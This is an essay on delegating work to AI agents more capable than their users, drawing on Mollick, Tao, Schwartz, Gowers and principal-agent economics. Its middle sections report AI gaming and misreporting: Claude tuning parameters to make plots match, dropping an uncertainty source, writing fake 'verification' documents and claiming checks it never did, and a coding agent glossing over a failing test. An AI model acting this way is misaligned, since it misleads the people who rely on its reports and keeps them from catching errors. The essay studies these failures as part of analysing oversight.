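# Offloading and collaboration: delegating work to agents more capable than oneself

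## What is the difference between offloading work and collaborating on it?

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while keeping a stake in how it turns out. A board delegates to a manager, and a patient to a surgeon. Since 2025, a growing number of people have also delegated to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal rather than answer one question at a time. Delegation is easiest when the person delegating knows enough to check the result, as an editor does with an article. People often know less than that, but they still rely on surgeons, who are held to account by licensing, reputation and the courts. AI systems now outperform their users at a growing range of tasks, but the safeguards for relying on them are less settled.

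Economists have a standard vocabulary for all this. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority". The authority matters. A typist who copies out a letter word for word decides almost nothing, while an accountant decides a good deal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, make a similar point about software: cutting a job into pieces is only part of delegating it, because somebody also has to assign authority and responsibility for the outcome. (In computing, "agent" has a second meaning, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. An AI agent working for a user is an agent in both senses.)

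Offloading means handing over a task and taking back the result, with no part in the decisions along the way. For example, a freelance translator (the principal) hires an accountant (the agent) to prepare a tax return. In the first year, the translator posts a folder of receipts and gets back a completed form to sign. The accountant has already decided whether the spare bedroom counts as an office and whether the cost of a new computer goes into this year's return or several years' returns. The translator may never learn that these questions came up.

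In the second year, the translator and the accountant sit down for an afternoon. The accountant explains the choice about the computer, and the translator mentions expecting a much better income next year, which was not in the folder of receipts. They agree to spread the cost so that some of it falls in the better year. This is collaboration, because the principal works on the task with the agent and shares in the decisions.

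The accountant was far better at tax than the translator in both years. The capability gap is the amount by which an agent is better than the principal at a given task. It depends on both the people and the task, so if the same two people had to deal with a contract in Portuguese, the translator would be ahead. The translator was also legally responsible for the return in both years. The IRS (2025), the US tax agency, reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for everything on their return regardless of who prepares it, and advises them to review it before signing and ask about anything unclear.

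Offloading lets users get more done and attend to higher-level tasks, "but it comes at the cost of disengaging with the output", according to *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which sets out patterns for working with AI. The paper recommends verifying selectively and taking the work back when the output falls short of expectations, which assumes the user can tell when it does.

### Four positions of a principal

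Whether the principal can tell depends on what the principal knows about the work. Most cases fall under one of four positions:

1. The principal could do the work. With one salary and a savings account, the translator could fill in the form over a weekend, and pays the accountant to get the weekend back. If a line looks odd, the translator can work it out again from scratch.
2. The principal could not do the work quickly, but can follow each step. With freelance income and a home office, the form would take weeks of reading. Still, when the accountant explains a deduction and points to the rule, the translator can see that the rule applies.
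3. The principal can judge only the finished result. Once the translator has income from several countries, the reasoning is out of reach. What remains is to compare the totals with the bank statements and ask whether the final figure is plausible. (Tax fits this position badly, since a return can look right and be wrong.)
4. The principal can see only what happens afterwards. The translator signs, and two years later a letter from the tax office arrives or does not. No letter is weak evidence that the return was correct, because the tax office examines only some returns.

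Management researchers have long distinguished between watching the work and judging the result. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asked whether an organisation's managers understand how the work turns inputs into outputs, and whether they can measure the outputs. Managers of a tin-can plant understand the process so well that anyone who watches the workers and machines can know that proper cans are coming out "even without looking" at them. The owner of a high-fashion boutique cannot write down what makes a good buyer, but can measure each buyer's markdowns, turnover and profit margin. The Apollo moon programme allowed both kinds of check, because engineers could specify every step and could easily tell whether the capsule had reached the moon and returned. Hundreds of ground controllers monitored the steps anyway, because a single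 failure would have been so serious.

In a corporate research laboratory, nobody can write rules that lead to a breakthrough, and the worth of a discovery may take fifty years to become clear. Ouchi argues that such laboratories instead select people with great care and keep up the rituals (conferences, journal articles) that reward the right attitudes. People who cooperate must either "be able to trust each other or to closely monitor each other". Ouchi did not ask whether the manager could do the job personally. That question is worth asking when someone delegates to an AI system, because a principal who can do the work can always check it, as a last resort, by doing it again.

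The same person can be in a strong position when using an AI system for one task and a weak position when using it for another, partly because tasks differ in what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to validate an outcome. A computer can check a formal proof, while open-ended research needs either expensive oversight or an agent whom the principal already trusts. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described using AI in different ways on a single project in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (June 2026). He was finishing a book about working with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you". He thinks AI writes poorly at length, so he drafted every chapter himself and used AI for feedback and as a second check on facts. A coding agent built the book's website in minutes from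 a few instructions and some later suggestions, and he preferred it to the site for an earlier book, which had taken hours by hand. For a page aimed at AI systems that recommend books to their users, he let an agent test versions on dozens of models and produce the final draft.

### From partners to audience

Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) described AI as a sort of intern or co-worker whose errors the user corrects. By September 2025 Mollick thought the relation was changing. The essay *On Working with Wizards* describes a move "from partners to audience, from collaboration to conjuring". The user makes a vague request, waits, and receives something sophisticated without taking part in the process. In the terms above, users who expected to collaborate ended up offloading. Mollick reported three trials.

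For the first, Mollick loaded *Co-Intelligence* and about 140 newsletter posts into NotebookLM, a Google research tool, and asked for a video on what had happened in AI since the book. The tool made one in a few minutes, and Mollick watched it several times and checked every fact. All the numbers were correct, including some exam results that Mollick could not remember citing. The only substantive complaint was that the video should have said Mollick was one of several co-authors of a study. Mollick had no way of knowing how the system had picked its points and slides.

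In a second, harder trial, Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model for paying users, Mollick's first major academic paper and told it to criticise the paper's methods, find better ones and apply them. The paper had taken more than a year to write and had passed peer review at a major journal. After nine minutes and forty seconds, the model returned a detailed critique, which reported new statistical simulations and concluded that the paper's main claim held up. It also pointed out a small error that nobody had noticed, a mismatch between numbers in two tables whose connection the paper never spelled out. Mollick confirmed the error but could not find out how the model had found it, "nor whether the other things it claimed to have done happened as described".

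In the third, Mollick gave Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, a spreadsheet from his classes that modeled the finances of a small desk manufacturer. He asked it to adapt the spreadsheet to a cheese shop while keeping the lesson intact. The model produced the new workbook within minutes. Mollick checked it carefully and would have done a few things differently, such as using fewer business days in the year, but he considered these differences of opinion. The model had also repaired the spreadsheet twice unprompted while working, and Mollick saw only its summary of the steps.

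Mollick was well placed to judge the results because he is an expert in all three tasks, knew the source material intimately, and compared the results to a few hours' work by a graduate student. But the process was missing each time. The re-analysis comes closest to a case of an agent outperforming its principal, since the model found an error that Mollick and the journal's reviewers had missed. Even there, the error was easy to confirm once the model had pointed it out.

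Mollick makes the general claim that "competence and opacity rise together", meaning that the better an AI system gets at analysis, the harder it becomes to notice when the analysis is wrong. By contrast, a driver whose satellite navigation fails soon reaches a dead end, and a bad film recommendation does no harm. Mollick also argues that people most want help with the tasks they are least able to verify, and that each task they hand over is a lost chance to build the judgement that verifying takes. These claims are plausible, but three trials, each run once and in an expert's own field, cannot establish them. Mollick writes that some AI work is too sophisticated for its user to check, but none of the three trials is an example.

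One of the essay's readers objected in a comment that much of the opacity is a design choice. An AI agent is a loop of calls to tools, such as running a program or opening a file, and its designers decide whether the user sees them. The reader's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which displays its reasoning and tool calls as it works. The reader often interrupts it when it takes a wrong approach. Most often, the reader catches it failing a test, dismissing the failure as minor, and preparing to summarise the work as if nothing were wrong.

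The reply is correct but incomplete. A programmer who can see a failing test can follow the steps, and a product that hides them needlessly leaves that programmer judging only the result. But a process can also be opaque because the user can't make sense of the steps, and displaying them doesn't solve that. Mollick had already pointed out that even with every step visible, following the work would take expertise in many fields, "from coding to entrepreneurship". The work can also take a long time to follow. In *The twilight of the chatbots* (June 2026), Mollick described a newer model working alone for nine hours on complex software projects. A user who watched all nine would lose much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

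### Capability and participation

In Mollick's account, the AI gets better and the user drops out. These are separate changes, because the principal or the product's designer chooses how much the principal takes part, whatever the agent's capability. The translator, for example, went from offloading to collaboration while the accountant's skill at tax stayed the same.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate the difference with a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer it runs on stay the same, and only the user's role varies. As an operator, the user decides what to look up and when, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, leaves the reading to the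 agent, keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over at any moment. As a consultant, the user answers the agent's questions and can pause it or ask for changes, but cannot take control. The last two roles, approver and observer, involve the user even less. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which the designers built the agent to operate without its user, so an agent's autonomy need not match its capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a program that does little more than call a calculator run all day unsupervised.

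The two are easy to confuse in practice, partly because of how researchers measure them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adopts the same distinction and observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating an agent's technical abilities on their own scale, apart from what its operators permit it to do. Users seem to treat participation as their own choice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, concludes that the relation between person and AI is "not a fixed property of a task" but something users construct through their behavior.

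In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks from work and daily life. After controlling for trust and other factors, they found no relationship between how much close collaboration people thought a task needed and how much of it they wanted the AI to do. In about a quarter of the written answers, people wanted the AI both to help them and to do the work itself. One respondent would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The scenarios were hypothetical and most respondents already knew AI well, so the findings reflect the stated preferences of people comfortable with the technology.

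The two questions are still related in practice, because a wide capability gap makes it harder to take part usefully. If the translator approves the foreign-income pages line by line without understanding them, they are not sharing in the decisions, even though they are present for each one.

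## What does comparing AI to an undergraduate, a PhD student or a peer explain?

Researchers who use AI often describe it by academic rank, probably because universities have centuries of practice in delegating work to people who start out knowing much less than their supervisor and sometimes end up knowing more. The four ranks are an undergraduate, a PhD student, a peer, and someone better than the supervisor. Assigning a rank to an AI system gives a rough idea of how good it is and suggests some ways to delegate to it, based on how supervisors delegate to people of that rank.

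### The four rungs

An undergraduate gets exercises for which the lecturer chooses the question, states it completely and already has the answer, so the lecturer can check the work by comparing answers. An undergraduate who helps in a laboratory gets similar work, such as sorting images by a written rule, and the supervisor can check it by redoing a few. Even International Mathematical Olympiad problems, however hard, resemble exercises because they have known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

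A PhD student gets a question that nobody has answered yet. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how theory students there progress. In the first year they mostly take classes. In the second, the supervisor picks a project for them, often a follow-up to an earlier study, with established methods and a clear endpoint. The supervisor could work out the answer, and so can spot where the student has gone wrong. From the third year on, students choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Over time, the supervisor comes to give students a topic instead of a plan, and to check the argument as a whole instead of each step.

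Peers decide together what to work on, rather than one assigning work to the other. Two mathematicians, for example, choose a problem that interests both, divide it according to what each knows, and revise the question as they go. Each can follow most of the other's reasoning and trusts the rest, but that trust has limits. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in an interview with The Atlantic, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof, and that mathematics projects therefore rarely have more than five members.

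Supervisors working with someone more capable than themselves can say what they want and why, but they cannot write the plan. They can check whether the result looks plausible, or wait to see what happens when somebody uses it. They still formally choose the question, but they would be wise to ask the agent which questions are feasible.

As an undergraduate becomes a PhD student and then a peer, the supervisor's lead in skill shrinks and the student's freedom grows. In a university these change together, because students earn freedom by showing skill. For an AI system, the developer or the user decides separately how much freedom to allow. Calling a system "PhD-level" could therefore mean either that its work is good or that it needs little supervision.

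### From mediocre student to research intern

In September 2024 Tao tried o1, an early OpenAI model built to reason through problems, and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. The remark went viral, and within weeks Tao told The Atlantic that people had misread it. He said the comparison covered only the tedious part of a research assistant's job, such as working out the details of a computation. Tao had given the model a problem he already knew how to solve. It ignored his first hint, followed his method reasonably well once corrected, got stuck again, and never found the clever steps.

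By March 2026 Tao thought much more highly of AI. OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026), an article on the company's teaching site, reports him saying that in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". He was delegating literature searches, code, plots and long routine calculations to AI. He still considered the models useful assistants rather than peers, because they were less helpful as a source of deep original ideas. Two months earlier, OpenAI had rated the models more highly in *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), whose title gives AI the role of a peer.

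In *Centaur Math* (Computational Complexity, August 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared working with AI to having "a pretty good PhD student" who knows a huge amount of mathematics and codes superbly, "but still needs direction, encouragement and verification". *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) similarly says that AI is producing results at the level of PhD researchers, but that the models are "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians.

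OpenAI has used comparisons like these as targets. On a livestream in autumn 2025, The Information reported, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself.

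The objection is fair, although the definition is modest and OpenAI published figures that weaken its own headline. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI staff also still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. The automated researcher planned for 2028 is meant to do higher-level work than the intern, but still under human supervision.

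In November the company followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Their average performance on these tasks may well match an intern's, but a manager who delegated by that label would review their training-run checks too much and their inference code too little.

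### Schwartz's experiment

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz tested the student comparison by supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as if it were a student. Anthropic, the model's developer, published Schwartz's account on its site in March 2026. Schwartz chose a second-year problem because language models could already do first-year coursework, so testing them on it would show nothing new. And if a model could not manage a project where Schwartz knew what the answer should look like and could check every step, it certainly could not manage the open-ended work of later years.

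The problem came from particle physics. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. It is 0 for two narrow jets flying in opposite directions and 1 for a spray that is even all round. Three particles can reach at most 3/4, when they share the energy equally and fly apart at angles of 120 degrees. A higher value takes at least four particles. Just above 3/4, the standard approximation produces terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C approaches 3/4. Resummation fixes this by adding up the most troublesome terms from every order of the approximation so that the total stays finite. Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation alone.

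Schwartz first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then set rules for coaching one of them, Claude Code. He would give it only text instructions, and would not edit files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if he had also obtained it by text prompts. All three models drafted plans, he had them merge the best ideas, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in a separate file that it could look up later. Claude got through the stages in about two and a half hours, though it once said it was ready for Stage 2 when half of Stage 1 was undone. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and produced a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

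The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that kept them from matching. In the worst case, Schwartz had asked for a plot with a band showing the prediction's uncertainty, calculated by the standard method, which combines three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one of them because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When Schwartz asked for checks, Claude produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

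A more serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into pieces that can be computed separately. Every later result depended on this formula. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz missed the error at first. It took him hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then got it fixed with one short prompt, telling Claude which part was wrong and asking it to derive a new function from first principles.

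Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and treated agreement among all three as a good sign. He still found a few places where all three had missed terms. For example, none of them could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π). Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, describes the same habit in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. Idrissi asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument, then reads it critically in person, because the models' agreement "is not a vote that settles the matter".

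Catching some of these errors took no knowledge of physics. Anyone could have counted the skipped tasks, and Claude itself found formulas that contradicted its notes once Schwartz told it to compare them one by one. A well-taught student might have noticed the missing source of uncertainty, but only by checking how the plot was made, since it looked as one would hope. Only someone who knew the theory well enough to distrust a natural-looking formula, or a result that three models had approved, would have caught the faulty factorization formula or the missing terms.

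The finished paper took 110 drafts and 36 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Schwartz estimates that it would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months working alone. He estimates a tenfold speed-up, which is near the top of the range those figures imply, and he had no run without AI to compare it with. In the paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), he credits Claude with all the calculations and takes full responsibility for the content.

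He concluded that models had reached second-year level by December 2025 and, in an extrapolation he acknowledged was blunt, that they would reach the level of a finished PhD or a postdoc around March 2027. That forecast was too slow for at least one area of mathematics. In May 2026 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some open questions about sets of whole numbers. One was how large the numbers in a set must be for adding them in pairs to give a chosen number of different totals. The best known bound grew exponentially with the size of the set. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) reports that the model took 17 minutes to find a bound that grew only with the square of the set's size, and that Gowers checked the argument himself.

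He then asked the model about adding more than two numbers at a time, where the best known result was in a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student who had worked on the subject in a summer programme for undergraduates. In under two hours, including write-ups, the model improved Rajagopal's exponential bound to a polynomial one. Gowers judged the result worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", but he did not supervise the work in any ordinary sense. He put his own mathematical input at zero and did not check the result, because that would have meant studying Rajagopal's paper first. He relied instead on Rajagopal, who checked it and declared it almost certainly correct.

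### Where the comparison breaks down

Supervising a student gets easier over time because the student learns from correction. In 2024, Tao considered this the key difference between students and AI. A model told that its approach doesn't work may apologise, change course and then return to the original approach, and in a new session "you go back to square one". Schwartz had a similar problem with Claude, which kept returning to textbook conventions after it had written down the different ones that the paper used. He gave it a file of standing instructions, one of which forbade it to skip steps with phrases like "this becomes", but the file helped only a little. A supervisor who checks every line in a student's first year can expect to check less by the third, whereas a model's user has to write better instructions or wait for the developer to release a better model.

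Students also have a reputation to protect. A student who reported checks they never did would risk a reference and perhaps a career, and supervisors rely on that risk, perhaps more than they notice. Claude reported that it had verified things when it had not, and it faced no such consequences. Schwartz dealt with this by telling Claude to check again until nothing new turned up, but if he pressed too hard, Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want.

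Claude also works much faster than a student. A student who spends a year on a project sees the supervisor most weeks, so wrong turns come up along the way. Schwartz remarks that no graduate student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. By the time he wrote his account, he was running four or five projects at once and moving between windows to check on them. But speed also helps with checking. A test that might take a student two weeks to learn and carry out took Claude about five minutes, so an expert who knows which tests to ask for can ask for many more.

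Last, a supervisor knows that students usually go wrong in the hard parts, and so can read those closely and skim the rest. This is a bad way to read a model's work, because models also fail at easy steps. *The Social Proof*, based on interviews with thirty mathematicians during 2025, reports that models could find a key step and then drop a term from one line to the next. The physicist Jacques Distler gives a more extreme example in the comments to *Code* (2026). A colleague had been trying to get Claude to evaluate a set of Feynman diagrams, a calculation that any second-year graduate student can do and that software packages have done for decades. Distler called the results "nothing short of hopeless" and planned to do the work by hand. This is one anecdote from May 2026, the same month as Gowers's experiment, and there is no record of the prompts. But Schwartz had placed Claude at the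 level of a second-year graduate student only five months before.

The comparison remains useful only as advice on how to assign work. Schwartz got the best results by giving Claude small tasks, one at a time, with a written summary after each, as a careful supervisor would with a beginner. He also points out that he would have had to check every step of a new student's first project anyway.

### What supervision is for

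Some critics think the comparison is wrong from the start because it treats the student as a source of labour. Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, imagines two first-year PhD students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a project that the supervisor could finish in a month or two and that should take a beginner a year. Alice struggles through hers, while Bob has an AI agent read, code and write for him. Each publishes a sound paper, and their weekly meetings look the same from outside, but only Alice has learned to do research. The projects were meant to train scientists, and the supervisor had little need for the papers themselves.

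Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes a less obvious loss. A professor can try out a half-formed idea on an AI system and get an answer in minutes, instead of giving it to a student who might take a week. The student then misses the chance to learn how to turn an idea into a question. Gowers similarly worries about the gentle open problems that supervisors used to give beginners, since a model can now solve them first. When a reader suggested passing the diagrams to a graduate student, Distler replied that students should get the stimulating part of a project and not just the tedium. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that graduate education should rely less on papers alone and more on talks, oral examinations and mentoring, which would make it easier to tell a Bob from an Alice.

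Schwartz answers part of this. He writes that graduate students often appear on papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone knows the supervisor is to blame if something is wrong. On that view, answering for an AI system's calculations is nothing new for a professor. This reply addresses responsibility but not training. Schwartz does concede that the grunt work he was glad to hand over is one of the main ways students learn, but Ergosphere's essay overlooks this concession when it criticizes him on the point.

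The essay's sharper claim is that in Schwartz's experiment "the supervision is the physics". If Bob had been in charge, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. That seems right for December 2025. The essay also predicts that better models will still need a supervisor who knows what the answer should look like, but Gowers's experience doesn't fit this prediction well. Gowers did not know what the answer should look like and contributed no mathematics. Rajagopal, who understood the subject, checked the proof and helped steer the work. Through Gowers, he asked the model whether sets with certain properties could exist, and its answer supplied the main new idea. The work still needed his expertise, but he did not know beforehand whether such sets were possible and could not have said what the answer should look like.

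### The top rung

Comparing AI to an undergraduate or a PhD student suggests how to supervise it, because professors have been both. They know how to set a second-year project, having done one. Few have directed someone who is better than they are at everything the project requires, because a student who gets that far graduates, and other experts in the field then check their work.

Fortnow's essay uses chess to suggest what might come next. For a short time, a person working with a program could beat both the best human players and the best programs. Now a person who departs from the program's advice only plays worse. If research went the same way, the human direction that Fortnow's "pretty good PhD student" still needs would make its work worse. However, chess is a limited guide because its rules fix what counts as winning, while in research someone has to decide what is worth finding out.

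In *Mathematicians: Let's Surf This Wave* (2026), the mathematician Michael Freedman advises colleagues to reverse the roles by letting the AIs teach them everything they can about a problem, then pushing until the AIs are stuck. This is good advice only while AIs still get stuck, and following it takes time because a person can learn only so fast. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates being only about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI, though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. This is partly because some steps still go badly, but dynomight also counts understanding the result as part of the job, which limits the productivity gain however good the AI becomes.

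Work done with AI can be far longer than a person can practically read. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages on 20 November. The hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, had been unproven for about 150 years. The same day, Alpöge published a formal version of the proof, 17 million lines long, in a language that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. No supervisor has ever marked a thesis that long, and experience supervising students doesn't show how to begin checking this one.

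Comparing AI to an undergraduate, a PhD student or a peer also leaves out motive, because the comparison ranks agents by skill alone. A supervisor seldom has to ask whether a PhD student is really trying to solve the problem. The student wants the degree, and usually a career among people who will read the thesis, and so does roughly what the supervisor wants even in the parts of the work that nobody checks. Greater skill does not give an AI system these motives, and at the highest level of skill in the comparison, the supervisor can check almost none of the work.

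## What does the economics of principals and agents say about an agent who knows more?

Economists who study delegation start with motive, which the comparison with students leaves out. In their standard model, the agent wants something slightly different from what the principal wants and knows things the principal doesn't. This private knowledge takes two forms. Hidden information is what the agent knows before the work starts. The accountant may see that a tax return will take an hour, while the translator, who can't tell, agrees to pay for a day. Hidden action is what the agent does out of sight, such as skimming the receipts instead of reading them.

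A conflict of interest does little harm when the agent has no private information. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a result by the economists Laffont and Martimort that, in this case, the principal can write a contract that makes even an agent with conflicting aims act exactly as the principal would have. For example, the contract could deny the fee to an accountant who skimmed.

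*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A miner finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and the probability of the larger find is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner shirks. The miner's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 10 for working hard. An owner who could watch the miner would pay $100 on condition of hard work, just enough to make up for the effort, and would keep $1,400 on average.

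An owner who sees only the gold has to offer a bonus for a good find to get the miner to work. The paper mistakenly puts the necessary bonus at $100. At that level, the miner still does better by shirking, because a one-third chance of the bonus without effort is better than a two-thirds chance with effort that lowers the miner's utility by 10. The bonus would have to be $900, which would leave the owner with $900 on average. The owner does better by paying nothing and letting the miner shirk, which leaves $1,000 on average, $400 less than an owner who could watch the miner would have.

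Jensen and Meckling call a shortfall like this $400 the residual loss, which is what the principal loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. It is one of three parts of agency costs. The second is what the principal spends on monitoring, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay policies as well as observation. If a foreman could make shirking visible for $150, the owner should hire one. The third is bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad behaviour. For example, the miner might pay for an independent inspection. Jensen and Meckling add that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including writing their paper together, so collaborating with an agent doesn't eliminate them.

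Researchers have begun applying the same analysis to AI services. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a provider who privately chooses between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one, and decides how much computation to use, while the customer sees only the quality of the result. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the customer can pay to inspect the work further, and the aim is to minimize the total of payments and inspection costs. Both papers assume that the customer can get some measure of quality, which is often hard to get in expert services such as medicine and car repair.

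### Losses without a conflict of interest

The miner shirks because effort is unpleasant, but an AI system might fail its principal without having any such preference. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a chain in which a client hires a wealth manager, who instructs an AI system. The paper models the AI as carrying out its specification, with no interests of its own and no choice about how hard to work, so incentives affect only the manager. If the client wants to keep some inherited shares and the manager forgets to include that in the instructions, the AI may sell them while doing exactly what the manager asked.

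Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a loss that occurs when the agent relies on wrong information. An agent choosing a supplier may use a vendor's web page that the principal never sees. If the page is wrong, the principal gets a sensible-looking recommendation and has no reason to question it. Incentive pay does not prevent this, because the agent was already trying to do the job.

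According to a standard statement of American agency law, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". But even an automaton like that would disregard anything its commands left out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much harm such omissions can do. In one of their examples, a system ranks posts for a website whose designers value the sum of four scores: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

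Suppose revenue and engagement each start with a score of 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards the two measured goals, revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. A person would stop there, but the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and, if scores can't go below zero, the other two are at zero. The total is now about 14, lower than at the start, although the score that the designers asked for has risen throughout.

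Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally under certain conditions. If the principal cares about more things than the instructions mention, all of them compete for limited resources, and the unmentioned ones can fall far enough, then pursuing the instructions indefinitely makes the principal worse off without limit. A weak system might never get past the peak, so greater capability alone can cause the harm. The paper's remedy is for the principal to revise the goal at regular intervals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared the problem to business contracts, which parties often leave incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate. Revising the goal is a form of collaboration, and it works only if the principal notices what has got worse.

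### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why keeping the right to approve every decision may do little to protect a principal from these problems. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose. Another of their examples is a thesis adviser and a student.

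In their model, a principal and an agent choose one project or none from several that look identical at first. The principal's favourite is worth B to the principal. The agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align. Each can put in effort to learn what every project is worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing.

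The principal has the formal right to decide. An informed principal picks their own favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends their own favourite and the principal approves it, because picking a project blindly might be disastrous and doing nothing brings no gain. If neither is informed, they do nothing. So the agent in effect decides only when the agent is informed and the principal isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The numbers below are invented to show how much this probability can vary.

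| What happens | Principal knows the field well (E = 0.9, e = 0.5) | Agent knows far more (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent is informed, and in effect decides: (1 − E)e | 0.05 | 0.855 |
| Both are informed, and the principal can overrule: Ee | 0.45 | 0.095 |
| Only the principal is informed, and decides: E(1 − e) | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens: (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.05 | 0.045 |

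The agent's share of decisions rises from 5% to 85.5%, although the same party still holds the formal right to decide. That right matters only when the principal and the agent are both informed, which happens 45% of the time in the first case and 9.5% in the second.

The principal's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of learning, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If B is 100, this comes to 90 + 5α for the well-informed principal and 10 + 85.5α for the poorly informed one. Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the first principal's payoff by less than 4 points and the second's by about 60. The less a principal knows about the field, the more their payoff depends on the agent sharing their interests.

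A better-informed agent also gives the principal less reason to learn. In the model, becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With α at 0.9, that falls from 0.55B when e is 0.5 to 0.145B when e is 0.95, so a principal who responds sensibly to a better agent will check less. The agent may also have less reason to explain. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from helping the principal become informed only if the subordinate can expect the principal's favourite to bring them more than e times the benefit of their own. At e = 0.5 a moderate overlap of interests is enough, but at e = 0.95 their interests have to coincide almost completely.

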